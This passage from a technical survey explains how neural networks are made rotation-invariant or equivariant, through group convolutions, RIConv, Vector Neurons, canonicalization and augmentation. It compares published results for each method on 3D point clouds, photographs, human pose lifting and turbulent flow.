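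This weight sharing is the only way to make a linear layer equivariant. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) cites a theorem that a linear layer is equivariant if and only if it is a group convolution.

The last step is pooling, which reduces the four orientation channels to an output that does not change when they shift. The maximum of the first layer's responses is 3 for both patches. Their average is 0 for every patch, because half a turn reverses the sign of this filter, so averaging before a nonlinear step can discard everything the filter measured. Hölzl and colleagues instead use the power spectrum, which measures how strongly the four responses vary at each frequency. It is (0, 40, 0, 40) for both patches and keeps more information than the average.

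Pooling should come late. Suppose one image contains two copies of the original patch side by side, and another contains the original next to the turned copy. Taking the maximum after the first layer gives (3, 3) for both images, so later layers cannot tell them apart. Cohen and Welling note more generally that once features are invariant, a network cannot check whether they are in the right arrangement. For tasks that label every pixel, the final output should turn with the image. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) describes pooling for these tasks and for tasks that give the whole image one label.

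An equivariant network needs invariant pooling to be an invariant classifier. In one version of their network, Hölzl and colleagues passed all four orientation channels to an unrestricted final classifier. Only 69% of its predictions stayed the same under quarter-turns, compared with 66% for the ordinary network. Judging a claim of "built-in rotation equivariance" therefore requires checking the last layer too.

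### Exactness and cost on images

Quarter-turns only move pixels to other positions on a square grid, so a network can handle them exactly. A 45° turn requires interpolating between pixels and pushes the corners out of the frame. Filters built from smooth circular functions can represent any angle, but the pixel grid still introduces small errors. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026), which fine-tunes pretrained networks to add an adjustable degree of equivariance, mentions an invariance error that remains because of such boundary effects.

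Sharing weights makes these networks smaller. A layer that mixes 96 channels into 96 others normally needs 9,216 weights. If the channels form 24 groups of four and follow the rule above, it needs 2,304. ConvNeXt, the standard network that Hölzl and colleagues modified, has 50.3 million parameters. Their complete network has 8.4 million and needs 37% fewer arithmetic operations. Its first implementation was still slower, processing 1,089 images per second compared with ConvNeXt's 2,321. It caught up only after the researchers reorganized the computation.

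Each new type of network needs its own way of handling rotation. Mamba networks process an image as a sequence of small patches in a fixed order, so rotating the image changes the sequence. In *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) replaced the paths along which the network reads the patches with four that map onto each other when the image is rotated by a quarter-turn, and adapted the other layers to match. They proved that quarter-turns then introduce no error.

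### Networks for 3D points

Laser scanners and depth cameras record objects as point clouds, which are lists of positions in space. The points do not lie on a grid, so a network can be exactly invariant to every 3D rotation. Two main methods achieve this.

*Rotation Invariant Convolutions for 3D Point Clouds Deep Learning* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2019) presents RIConv, which replaces coordinates with distances and angles. For a reference point $p$, RIConv finds the nearest neighbours and their centre $m$. It describes each neighbour $x$ by its distances to $p$ and $m$ and by two angles measured relative to the line from $p$ to $m$. If $p$ is at (0, 0, 0), $m$ at (1, 0, 0) and $x$ at (0, 1, 0), the distances are 1 and about 1.41 and the angles are 90° and 45°. Rotating or moving the whole object changes none of these numbers. The network divides the neighbours into bins along the line,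 takes the maximum of the learned features in each bin, and applies an ordinary one-dimensional convolution to the bins.

The line is undefined if $p$ and $m$ coincide, so RIConv then uses the farthest neighbour instead of the centre. The description also loses information: a neighbour at (0, 0, 1) gives the same four numbers as the one at (0, 1, 0), because both are equally far from $p$ and $m$. *RIConv++* (2022) adds the relations between neighbours and bases its features on a local axis that is more stable than a full local coordinate system.

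*Vector Neurons* (Litany, Duan and colleagues, 2021) keeps directions throughout the network. Each feature is a 3D vector instead of a single number, so a layer holds a matrix $V$ with one row per feature. Rotation multiplies $V$ on the right by a matrix $R$, while the layer's weights $W$ multiply it on the left. Since $W(VR)=(WV)R$, rotating before or after applying the weights gives the same result, so the layer is equivariant for any weights. As before, a constant bias would break this.

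The usual rule of setting negative numbers to zero also fails, because it depends on the coordinate axes. It turns the vector (1, −2, 0) into (1, 0, 0). A quarter-turn about the vertical axis takes (1, −2, 0) to (2, 1, 0), which the rule leaves unchanged, but rotating the original result gives (0, 1, 0). Vector Neurons instead compute a direction $k$ from the input and remove any part of the vector that points against it. With $k=(0,1,0)$, the vector (1, −2, 0) becomes (1, 0, 0). After the quarter-turn, $k$ is (−1, 0, 0) and the result is (0, 1, 0). At the end, the network multiplies one set of vectors, $V$, by the transpose of another, $T$. The output is invariant because any rotation $R$ cancels: $(VR)(TR)^\top=VRR^\top T^\top=VT^\top$.

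Both designs are as exact in practice as in theory. In *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2027) measured how much further a network's internal description of an object drifted when they increased a rotation from 80° to 120°. On one dataset, the drift was 0.259 for PointNet, an ordinary point-cloud network, and statistically indistinguishable from zero for RIConv. For networks built from Vector Neurons, it was below 0.0001 on all five datasets. But these designs were more sensitive to noise in the points' positions.

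### Turning each input to a standard pose

Developers can also leave the network alone and rotate every input to a standard pose first, which is called canonicalization. A function $c$ estimates the pose, and any ordinary classifier $p$ processes the corrected input:

$$f(x)=p\big(c(x)^{-1}x\big).$$

The result is invariant if the estimate turns with the input, so that $c(gx)=g\,c(x)$. The corrected input is then $c(gx)^{-1}gx=c(x)^{-1}g^{-1}gx=c(x)^{-1}x$, the same as before.

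The filter from the earlier example can serve as a simple pose estimator if we take the orientation with the largest response as the pose. The pose is 180° for the original patch and 270° for the turned one. Turning each patch back by that amount gives $\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$ in both cases, so the classifier receives the same input whichever way the patch was turned.

However, this standard pose is upside down compared with the original, so a pretrained classifier that has seen mostly upright images may do badly on it. Mondal, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models*, address this by adding a training loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the pose estimator assigns to "no rotation", which trains the estimator to leave ordinary training images as they are. They applied the method to Segment Anything, a large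 model that outlines objects in images, and rotated the predicted outlines back afterwards. Handling quarter-turns added 0.3% to the parameters and 7.3% to the running time.

The pose estimator in this method is a small equivariant network. *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) instead uses an ordinary network, passing every rotated copy of the input through it and comparing each output with a reference vector. This works because rotating the input only changes the order of the copies.

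The extra loss also assumes that the training images share an orientation. Schmidt and Stober (2025), in *Robust Canonicalization through Bootstrapped Data Re-Alignment*, argue that images in real collections rarely do, which makes the pose estimator unreliable. During training, they repeatedly select the examples with the highest loss and rotate them towards the common pose. Correcting 1% of the examples every five passes through the data worked best.

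Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, use a method that needs no training. It searches for the transformation that makes an input look most like the training data, measured, for example, by its distance to the nearest training examples in the classifier's feature space. The search takes time and can make an upright image worse, so they skip it when the image already looks familiar enough. But an image can look familiar in the wrong pose. An upside-down 6 may already look like an ordinary 9, and the search would then leave it alone.

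Invariance can also fail when two poses fit equally well. For example, the patch $\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$ gives the responses (−2, −2, 2, 2), so two poses tie for best. If the estimator always picks the first, the patch and its rotated copy end up in different poses, and the classifier may give different answers. Lindner and colleagues' method doesn't guarantee a unique best pose, so it doesn't guarantee invariance.

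A simpler way to adapt a finished classifier is to run it on every rotated copy of the input and average the outputs. The average is exactly invariant if the rotations form a finite group, but each rotation requires a full run of the model, so quarter-turns require four. Zhao and colleagues add that the network processes the copies separately, so it cannot combine information from different orientations before the outputs are averaged.

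### Teaching invariance through training

Rotation augmentation, which trains the network on randomly rotated images, requires no change to the network and works for any range of angles, including ranges such as ±30° that do not form a group. However, it does not guarantee invariance. When Hölzl and colleagues trained the ordinary network on images in all four orientations, 90% of its predictions stayed the same under quarter-turns. The network also has to learn several rotated versions of the same filter, which uses some of its capacity.

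A related method penalizes changes in the embedding, the list of numbers that the final classifier receives. Chowdhury and colleagues train with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y)+\lambda\sum_{k}\Big(1-\cos\big(z(x),z(T_k(x))\big)\Big),$$

where CE is the usual classification loss, $z(x)$ is the embedding, and $\lambda=0.5$. The transformations $T_k$ are a random 3D rotation, added noise, and hiding the points that would be invisible from one side. If rotation leaves the embedding's direction unchanged, the cosine is 1 and the penalty is 0. A cosine of 0.8 adds 0.1 to the loss. A network could avoid the penalty by giving every object the same embedding, but it could then no longer classify them, and the first term would rise.

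This method can include disturbances that do not form a group, such as noise and hidden points. Like augmentation, it encourages invariance on the training examples but cannot guarantee it on other inputs.

| Method | Exactness | Main cost | Use with a pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group convolution with invariant pooling | Exact for quarter-turns, approximate for other angles | A redesigned network, with fewer parameters | Ordinary pretrained weights do not fit |
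| RIConv | Exact for all 3D rotations | Hand-designed features that lose some information | Needs a new network |
| Vector Neurons | Exact for all 3D rotations | Special versions of most layers | Needs a new network |
| Canonicalization | As consistent as the pose estimate | A small extra network, or a search for each input | Yes, even without retraining the classifier |
| Averaging over rotated copies | Exact for a finite group | One full run per rotation | Yes, without retraining |
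| Rotation augmentation | Approximate | More varied data to learn from | Yes, through fine-tuning |
| Loss on the embedding | Approximate | Extra runs for the transformed copies during training | Yes, through fine-tuning |

A developer who needs guaranteed rotation invariance and can train from scratch has good reason to build it into the architecture. With a large pretrained model, canonicalization is usually the easiest way to come close to that guarantee. If the deployed images are only slightly tilted, augmentation over that range of angles may be enough, and a network invariant to all rotations would discard more information than necessary.

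### Why invariance reduces the need for data

A rotation-invariant network can represent fewer functions, so fewer labelled examples are needed to identify the correct one. For example, there are 16 black-and-white images of two by two pixels, and $2^{16}=65{,}536$ ways to divide them between two classes. The 16 images form 6 sets whose members are quarter-turn rotations of each other. An invariant classifier must give every image in a set the same class, which leaves $2^6=64$ possibilities. Six labelled images, one from each set, are then enough to identify the correct classifier, whereas all 16 would have to be labelled without the restriction.

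The reduction here is by a factor of 2.7, not 4, because some images look the same after a rotation and so have fewer distinct copies. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) shows that the factor can approach the size of the group as the number of examples grows.

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, calculate the gain for kernel regression, which predicts from similarities to training examples. With $n$ examples and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected error is proportional to

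$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2\,\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{M}/G)}{n}\right)^{s/(s+d/2)}.$$

Here $\mathcal{M}/G$ is the space of inputs after merging all transformed copies of an input into one point, $d$ is its dimension, and $s$ measures how smooth the true function is. A finite group divides the volume by the number of transformations in the group, so with the four quarter-turns, 1,000 examples have the same effect as 4,000 without the invariance. A continuous group can also lower the dimension, and 3D rotations can lower it by at most 3. For $s=4$, reducing $d$ from 6 to 3 raises the exponent from 0.57 to 0.73, so the error falls faster as data accumulate. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also prove that no method can improve on this rate.

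The theorem assumes that the true function is invariant, and it concerns in-distribution error. It covers neural networks only when they behave like kernel methods. Still, it fits Hölzl and colleagues' finding that their equivariant network's advantage shrinks as the training set grows.

### When the symmetry is wrong

The same restriction does harm if the label depends on orientation. An upside-down 6 looks much like a 9. If 6s and 9s were exact upside-down copies of each other, a network invariant to half-turns would have to give both the same answer, so it could be right on at most half of them. With ten equally common digits, its accuracy could not exceed 90%, however much data it had.

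Real handwriting is less clear-cut, because people write 6 and 9 slightly differently. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues distinguish two cases in *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025). In functional symmetry breaking, turning the input changes the correct answer, as with the arrow on a traffic sign. In distributional symmetry breaking, the answer stays the same but some orientations are more common than others. Photographs usually show coffee mugs upright, for example, but a mug on its side is still a mug. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues place 6 and 9 in the second case, because they are different digits that only look alike.

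Invariance can hurt even in the second case, because orientation may help to predict the label. Lawrence and colleagues prove this for linear regression when the true function is exactly invariant. If there are more features than examples, augmentation can increase the error when the invariant features are strongly correlated with features that change under the transformation. An ordinary model can use both kinds of feature, but augmentation makes the changing features useless.

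With enough examples, augmentation always helps in this linear model. For $d$ features, of which $d_0$ are invariant, it lowers the expected error from $\sigma^2 d/(n-d-1)$ to $\sigma^2 d_0/(n-d_0-1)$. With 100 examples, 50 features and 10 invariant ones, the error falls from $1.02\,\sigma^2$ to $0.11\,\sigma^2$. Averaging the trained model over the group is less reliable and can greatly increase the error when the data are not symmetric.

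In these results, the test data had the same mix of orientations as the training data. If that mix changes in deployment, orientation becomes a spurious feature, like the background in the foggy photographs. Where orientation determines the label, developers can keep the equivariant layers and leave out the invariant pooling. The final classifier still receives the orientation and can separate a 6 from a 9.

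### Measuring how symmetric a dataset is

Lawrence and colleagues also provide a test that shows whether a dataset favours certain orientations. It needs no labels.

1. Split the training inputs at random into two equal halves, and do the same with the test inputs.
2. Apply a random transformation from the group to each input in one half, and leave the other half unchanged.
3. Train a small classifier on the training inputs to tell transformed from unchanged inputs.
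4. Report its accuracy on the test inputs.

An accuracy of 50% means that the classifier finds no preferred orientation. For quarter-turns, the highest possible accuracy is 87.5%, because one in four random turns is 0° and leaves the image unchanged. These images make up an eighth of the data, and even the best possible classifier labels them as unrotated. If $m$ of the $r$ possible orientations are equally common and the others never occur, the best accuracy is $1-m/(2r)$. For example, it is 75% when two of four orientations are common. For continuous rotations, the accuracy can approach 100%.

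The MNIST digits score close to 87.5%. Hölzl and colleagues obtained 87.6% for photographs of aircraft, the maximum within sampling error, and 50.2% for microscope images of tissue. A preferred orientation may also come from the software that prepared the data. The small molecules in QM9 score 98.3% under 3D rotation, which Lawrence and colleagues trace to the program that generated the coordinates. Small pieces of the same molecules score only 65.9%, which may explain why equivariant layers can still help on such data.

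Because a high symmetry score does not show whether orientation is related to the label, Lawrence and colleagues also try to predict the label from an estimate of the pose alone, then repeat this after randomly rotating the inputs. For ModelNet40, a collection of 3D objects, rotation lowered accuracy from 12.5% to 8.9%, so pose carried some information about the class. For the QM9 properties they tested, the error changed by only 2% to 5%. They expect equivariance and augmentation to be most harmful where both the symmetry score and this measure of how pose relates to the label are high.

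The symmetry score alone is a poor predictor of whether an equivariant network will raise ID accuracy. Hölzl and colleagues found no correlation between the score and the accuracy gain across nine datasets. The aircraft photographs, which had the strongest preferred orientation, benefited most, and the tissue images benefited least.

The score is more useful for planning an OOD test. If it is close to the maximum, the held-out images have almost the same orientations as the training images, so ID accuracy is weak evidence of how well the network handles rotated inputs. Developers who expect such inputs in deployment need a rotated test set.

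## How rotation-invariant networks perform on shifted data

Research on 3D shapes provides the clearest results on rotated test sets. ModelNet40 stores its objects, such as chairs and aeroplanes, in a standard upright pose. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues tested RIConv on it in three settings, which differ in whether the objects rotate only about the vertical axis or arbitrarily in 3D. The table gives accuracies in these settings from *Rotation-Invariant Local-to-Global Representation Learning for 3D Point Cloud* (2020), except for the last row, which comes from *RIConv++*.

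| Network | Vertical-axis turns in training and testing | Vertical-axis turns in training, arbitrary rotations in testing | Arbitrary rotations in training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.2% | 16.2% | 75.5% |
| DGCNN | 92.2% | 20.6% | 81.1% |
| SFCNN (approximately invariant) | 92.3% | 85.3% | 91.0% |
| ClusterNet (invariant) | 87.1% | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| RIConv++ (invariant) | 91.2% | 91.2% | 91.2% |

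DGCNN, which is not rotation-invariant, scores one point higher than RIConv++ on in-distribution data but about 70 points lower when the test objects may lie on their side or upside down. Augmenting its training data with arbitrary rotations raises its accuracy on such objects from 20.6% to 81.1%, recovering most of the loss. *Endowing Deep 3D Models with Rotation Invariance Based on Principal Component Analysis* (2019) also found that augmentation helped but left a large gap.

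Papers from this period already reported that rotation invariance can lower accuracy. *Discrete Rotation Equivariance for Point Cloud Recognition* (2019) points out that randomly rotating upright objects discards their known orientation and lowers accuracy. In *A Rotation-Invariant Framework for Deep Point Cloud Analysis* (2020), several rotation-equivariant networks did much worse than the ordinary PointNet++ on unrotated objects.

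These tests suit invariant networks well because only rotation changes. Data from a new scanner usually differ in other ways too.

### Rotation and noise in point clouds

In November 2026, Chowdhury and colleagues released a benchmark of ten point-cloud networks. Five are standard designs, three are rotation-invariant (RIConv, RIConv++ and RISurConv) and two use Vector Neurons. The researchers tested them on five collections of objects, some from scans of real rooms, and rotated the objects, added noise to the points' positions or hid part of the surface. Built-in invariance nearly eliminated drift under rotation, but the three invariant networks were among the most fragile to noise in four of the five collections.

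The table shows accuracy on ten ModelNet40 classes. Each object is assigned to the class whose average embedding is nearest to its own. Training used turns of up to about 90° about the vertical axis, so a 120° turn is outside the training range. The noise has a standard deviation of 5% of the object's radius.

| Network | Unchanged objects | Turned by 120° | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 90% | 61% | 76% |
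| DGCNN | 94% | 67% | 85% |
| PointMLP | 91% | 86% | 58% |
| PointNet++ | 89% | 77% | 48% |
| RIConv (invariant) | 91% | 90% | 44% |
| RIConv++ (invariant) | 93% | 93% | 29% |
| VN-DGCNN (Vector Neurons) | 87% | 87% | 72% |

RIConv++ keeps its full accuracy when objects are rotated but loses 64 points when their surfaces become noisy. DGCNN handles noise better but loses accuracy under rotation. A developer who tested only rotation would choose RIConv++, which would be a poor choice for data from an imprecise scanner.

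One likely cause is that RIConv and its successors measure distances and angles from a local axis. They calculate this axis from a few neighbouring points, so small errors in those points' positions affect many measurements at once. Canonicalizing the inputs of the five standard networks led to a similar loss of accuracy. This involved turning each object so that the directions in which its points spread most lined up with fixed axes. Rotation then hardly affected accuracy, but average accuracy fell from 91.3% to 73.7% on clean objects and from 68.3% to 52.7% on noisy ones. Retraining the networks on canonicalized objects might have reduced this loss. Invariance is not the only source of sensitivity to noise, since the standard PointNet++ did almost as badly as RIConv.

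The researchers then retrained all ten networks with their invariance loss on the embedding, using rotated, noisy and partly hidden copies of each object. They tested the networks on ModelNet40-C, an independently designed benchmark with 15 types of corruption at five strengths. The best invariant network, RIConv++ (up from 77.5%), and the best standard network, PointMLP (up from 76.2%), tied at 82.3%. With two other random seeds, PointNet++ was the best standard network. Over all three seeds, PointNet++ averaged 82.3% and RIConv++ averaged 82.1%, though RIConv++ varied less from seed to seed.

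The corruptions were new to the networks, but some closely resembled the training copies. Nearly all of the improvement came from two types that remove part of the surface, much as hiding points did in training. Averaged over the ten networks, accuracy rose by 10.5 points on occluded objects and by 13.4 points on simulated laser scans. The most damaging corruption added stray background points, which resembled nothing in training. Accuracy on it was 29.9% before retraining and fell another 1.4 points afterward. The tie therefore shows how well the two designs respond to training on the right disturbances, but little about how they handle disturbances that nobody anticipated.

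Chowdhury and colleagues also trained the networks on the same altered copies without the invariance loss. Accuracy on occluded objects and laser scans rose even more, by 12.3 and 17.0 points, so the altered copies produced the gains. But accuracy on rotated, sheared and distorted objects fell by 5 to 6 points, a drop that the loss had limited to at most 1.3 points.

Some networks did not benefit. RISurConv's accuracy on clean objects fell from 89.2% to 75.3%, and it collapsed similarly with every seed. Introducing the loss gradually over the first ten epochs (passes through the training data) solved the problem for RISurConv but made three of the other networks worse. Neither network built from Vector Neurons improved on ModelNet40-C.

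Finally, the researchers retrained the five standard networks with much wider rotation augmentation, up to 270° in either direction about all three axes, while keeping the invariance loss. Accuracy then hardly depended on the angle, even at angles not used in training. But DGCNN's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 84.7% on clean objects and from 87.3% to 72.0% on noisy ones. Averaged over all angles, PointMLP was 3.7 percentage points less accurate than RIConv++, and PointNet++ was 10.4 points less accurate.

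PointNet++ was already 10.3 points behind on unrotated objects, so the wider augmentation had lowered its accuracy at all angles, not just large ones. An earlier test with 30 objects instead of 300 had appeared to show the gap opening at particular angles. That pattern disappeared in the larger sample, which shows that a few points on an accuracy curve can misleadingly suggest a weakness.

### Equivariance on ordinary photographs

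Most photographs are upright in both training and testing, so robustness to rotation offers little direct benefit. In a November 2026 study, however, Hölzl and colleagues found large gains from ConvNeXt-C4, their version of ConvNeXt that is equivariant to quarter turns. They trained the networks from scratch on nine datasets, with three seeds each. The table shows in-distribution accuracy on four of these datasets, ordered from smallest to largest, and the mean across all nine.

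| Dataset | ConvNeXt | ConvNeXt with quarter-turn augmentation | ConvNeXt-C4, invariant | ConvNeXt-C4, equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 29.1% | 16.0% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 35.8% | 25.1% | 27.7% | 38.5% |
| Food-101 | 69.4% | 68.9% | 78.7% | 79.0% |
| PCam (tissue) | 83.2% | 82.5% | 84.4% | 85.0% |
| Mean of all nine | 57.3% | 49.5% | 62.5% | 67.5% |

The equivariant version, which keeps the orientation channels and is not invariant, beat ConvNeXt on every dataset, by 10.26 points on average. The exactly invariant version gained about half as much on average. It did worse than ConvNeXt on SUN397, probably because the positions of the sky and the ground help identify a scene.

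The advantage shrank as the training set grew. Hölzl and colleagues fitted a line to the nine average gains, where $N$ is the number of training images:

$$\text{gain in points}=52.74-9.72\,\log_{10}N .$$

This predicts a gain of 13.9 points with 10,000 images and none with about 267,000. The break-even point is a rough estimate because it lies just beyond the largest dataset, which has 262,000 images. Pretraining both networks on ImageNet before fine-tuning them on each dataset reversed the result, leaving ConvNeXt-C4 an average of 2.84 points behind ConvNeXt. The datasets where equivariance had helped most were largely those where pretraining helped ConvNeXt most, so equivariance and pretraining seem to supply some of the same knowledge.

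A dataset's symmetry did not predict the benefit. The gain was 27.87 points on the aircraft images (Aircraft) but only 1.85 on the tissue images (PCam). This difference may partly reflect data size, since PCam is the largest dataset and Aircraft the second smallest. The gain also varied with the type of network. An equivariant transformer gained 10.54 points on average over an ordinary one, but only 2.60 on Aircraft.

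All of these are ID results. The researchers also compared ConvNeXt-C4 with ConvNeXt under a few natural shifts, none of which was mainly a change in orientation. ConvNeXt-C4 led by 15.26 points when the networks were trained on pet photographs and tested on a separate collection of dogs, by 1.49 points on a new collection of scenes, and by 2.25 points on tissue slides from other hospitals. The corresponding ID gains were 15.2, 2.7 and 1.8 points, so equivariance helped about as much on the new data as on the old. This fits the pattern of accuracy on the line, since ConvNeXt-C4 was the better model in general and the tests don't show any extra protection against shift. In a fourth test, on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, the pretrained ConvNeXt led by 4.45 points.

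### Human poses, aerial images and turbulent flows

Orientation has a more direct effect when the output should rotate with the input. In pose lifting, for example, a network estimates the 3D positions of a person's joints from their positions in a photograph. *On the Role of Rotation Equivariance in Monocular 2D-to-3D Human Pose Lifting* (Melnyk, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to handle rotation within the image. The errors in the table are average distances between the predicted and true joint positions.

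| Method | Original poses | Rotated poses | Handstands and cartwheels | Time per pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 62.9 mm | 209.6 mm | 155.3 mm | 0.39 ms |
| ResNet with rotation augmentation | 64.2 mm | 64.3 mm | 114.3 mm | 0.39 ms |
| ResNet with canonicalization | 63.6 mm | 63.6 mm | 122.3 mm | 0.92 ms |
| VN-Transformer (equivariant) | 76.1 mm | 76.1 mm | 171.2 mm | 4.28 ms |
| GotenNet (equivariant) | 75.9 mm | 75.9 mm | 160.1 mm | 14.38 ms |

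Augmentation removed nearly all of the extra error caused by rotation and added only 1.3 mm to the error on the original poses. The two equivariant architectures were less accurate, and on handstands and cartwheels they did worse than the unmodified ResNet. An exactly equivariant network makes errors of the same size in every orientation, but they can still be large.

Canonicalization worked much better for poses than it had for point clouds. Melnyk and colleagues rotate each pose until the line from pelvis to neck, a clear anatomical reference, points straight up, and train the network on the rotated poses. Chowdhury and colleagues had estimated the axes from the spread of the points and used them with networks that were already trained.

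In the test with handstands and cartwheels, the networks received the true joint positions in the image because the usual joint detector performed poorly on these sequences. A complete system would therefore still do poorly on them, even if its final stage handled rotation well.

Zhao and colleagues tested EQ-VMamba, their rotation-equivariant Mamba network, on 100 ImageNet classes. Without rotation augmentation, it was 88.5% accurate on upright images and on images rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The ordinary VMamba scored 88.0% on upright images and 75% to 77% on rotated ones. Training VMamba on images rotated by any angle raised its accuracy on rotated images to about 85% but lowered its accuracy on upright ones to 86.5%.

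They also tested segmentation, in which the network labels every pixel, and measured the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes. On ADE20K, a set of everyday scenes, rotation reduced the smaller VMamba's score from 40.2% to 16.0%, while EQ-VMamba stayed near 39.5%. On aerial images of Potsdam, rotation hardly affected VMamba, but EQ-VMamba still scored higher (59.5% versus 53.2%).

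Zhao and colleagues suggest that equivariance helps more on aerial and medical images because these have no upright direction. They measured this by mapping how often each class appears at each position in the image and calculating how much the map changes when the images are rotated. The change ranged from 0.10 to 0.86 for everyday scenes and was at most 0.05 for aerial and medical images.

This seems to contradict Hölzl and colleagues, who found no link between symmetry and benefit. The training procedures may explain part of the difference. Zhao and colleagues used networks pretrained on ImageNet for everyday scenes but trained from scratch on aerial and medical images. Hölzl and colleagues found that pretraining removes the advantage of equivariance, so the lack of pretraining may have contributed as much as symmetry to the larger gains on aerial images. Training pretrained and unpretrained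 networks on both kinds of image would separate the two explanations.

For physical systems, we can use the governing equations to check whether the symmetry is right. McConkey, Balla and colleagues (2026), in *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks*, trained networks to reconstruct the fine detail of turbulent channel flow from a coarse version. The equations of fluid motion have no preferred direction, so rotating the input must rotate the correct reconstruction in the same way, even though the channel walls make some directions more common in the data.

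When trained on 1,500 samples from the middle of the channel, the equivariant network had an error of 1.6 thousandths of the average flow speed at later times in the same flow, compared with 1.7 for an augmented network. Near the wall, the errors were 5.5 and 5.6. They were 6.5 and 6.6 in a flow with a Reynolds number about five times as high, which means a wider range of eddy sizes. In these figures the gap is the same in all three tests, although the researchers write that the equivariant network's advantage grows under shift.

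### Why the studies disagree about augmentation

Hölzl and colleagues advise developers to build rotation symmetry into the network instead of using heavy rotation augmentation. But Melnyk and colleagues found that augmentation took little compute and gave higher accuracy than specialized equivariant architectures.

| Study | Training data | Effect of augmentation on unrotated inputs | Built-in equivariance or canonicalization compared with augmentation |
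|---|---|---|---|
| Hölzl and colleagues | 3,300 to 262,000 photographs | Accuracy falls by 7.7 points on average | Invariant network 13.0 points better on unrotated images |
| Zhao and colleagues | 130,000 photographs | Accuracy falls by 1.5 points | Equivariant network 2.0 points better on upright images and over 3 points better on turned ones |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | 450 shapes | DGCNN's accuracy falls by 10.3 points | RIConv++ better by 3.7 to 10.4 points over all angles |
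| Melnyk and colleagues | Human3.6M, a collection of 3.6 million poses | ResNet's error rises by 2% | Canonicalization about equal, equivariant architectures about 12 mm worse |
| McConkey and colleagues | 1,500 flow samples | Error falls by up to about 10% | Equivariant network's error up to 6% lower |

**Data size.** An ordinary network has to learn each pattern in every orientation, which is harder with few examples. Hölzl and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since augmentation lowered accuracy by about 13 points on the aircraft dataset but by about one point or less on the three largest datasets. Data size cannot explain everything, because augmentation worked well with only 1,500 flow samples. But each of those samples contains many eddies that already point in different directions. McConkey and colleagues found that their ordinary network became more equivariant with more data,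 even without augmentation.

These studies generally trained augmented and ordinary networks for the same number of epochs (passes through the data). With random quarter-turns, each image appears upright only about 75 times in 300 epochs, but the test images are upright. Some of the measured drop in performance from augmentation may therefore come from stopping training too early. McConkey and colleagues cite earlier work in which augmented networks caught up with equivariant ones, given enough data and epochs. The comparisons here don't show how much ConvNeXt or DGCNN would gain from longer training.

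The 13-point advantage over augmentation was measured on networks trained from scratch. ConvNeXt overtook ConvNeXt-C4 after ImageNet pretraining, so this advantage is a poor guide to the results a developer would get from fine-tuning a large pretrained model.

An image classifier trained on rotated images has to give the same answer in every orientation, so it can no longer use orientation as a clue. In pose lifting and flow reconstruction, the target rotates with the input, so the network still keeps track of orientation. A list of joint positions is also simpler to rotate than a photograph, because rotating a photograph changes the pattern that every filter receives.

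The comparisons also vary in how similar the networks are apart from their symmetry. ConvNeXt-C4 and EQ-VMamba closely follow the ordinary networks they are compared with. GotenNet was designed for molecules and has little in common with ResNet, so its larger error may have nothing to do with equivariance. The canonicalized ResNet is a better control, and it performs about as well as the augmented ResNet.

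The evidence favours building the symmetry into the network when the dataset is small, the network is trained from scratch and a well-matched architecture exists. Augmentation or canonicalization is a sensible first choice when there is plenty of data or a pretrained model.

### Finding the cause of a failure

When a rotation-invariant network does badly on shifted data, the first thing to check is its accuracy on held-out in-distribution data. Assuming the wrong symmetry or discarding orientation information that the task needs usually lowers that accuracy too. If it is still high, the shift probably involves something other than rotation.

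The best comparison for an invariant network is an equivariant version of the same network that keeps the orientation channels. Comparing it with an ordinary network can be misleading, because the benefit of shared weights can hide the harm from losing orientation. On the aircraft, for example, the invariant ConvNeXt-C4 was 19 points better than ConvNeXt but 8 points worse than the equivariant version.

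**A shift that is not a rotation.** Developers can first check that the network is invariant by comparing its outputs on original and rotated inputs. This needs no labels, so they can do it on the new data. If the outputs agree, they can apply other likely changes, such as noise or missing points, to the in-distribution test set one at a time and see which reproduces the failure. For RIConv++, noise would cause an obvious drop in accuracy. They can then add the change that reproduced the failure to the training data.

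Similarly, in the pose-lifting study, ResNet's error rose from 62.9 to 144.0 mm on a second dataset of people, without any added rotation. Canonicalization reduced it only to 142.5 mm, and augmentation increased it to 152.3 mm. Replacing the detected joints with the true ones reduced ResNet's error to 109.1 mm, so part of the error came from the joint detector.

Hölzl and colleagues measured how much a trained equivariant network uses orientation by changing only its final classifier, which has a separate set of weights for each of the four orientation channels. They replaced all four sets with their average, so the classifier's output no longer depended on which channel a feature appeared in. For example, weights of 4, 0, 0 and 0 for one feature became 1, 1, 1 and 1. Accuracy fell by 9.19 points for networks trained from scratch and by 4.90 points for pretrained networks.

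This test is quick because it needs no retraining, but it overestimates how much invariance hurts performance. Networks trained from scratch with an invariant output were only 4.97 points worse than the equivariant ones, since they could learn to rely on other features. The gap can also shrink with more data, and was 0.6 points or less on the three largest datasets. Where the gap is large, keeping the orientation channels makes sense only if deployed images will have the same orientations as the training images.

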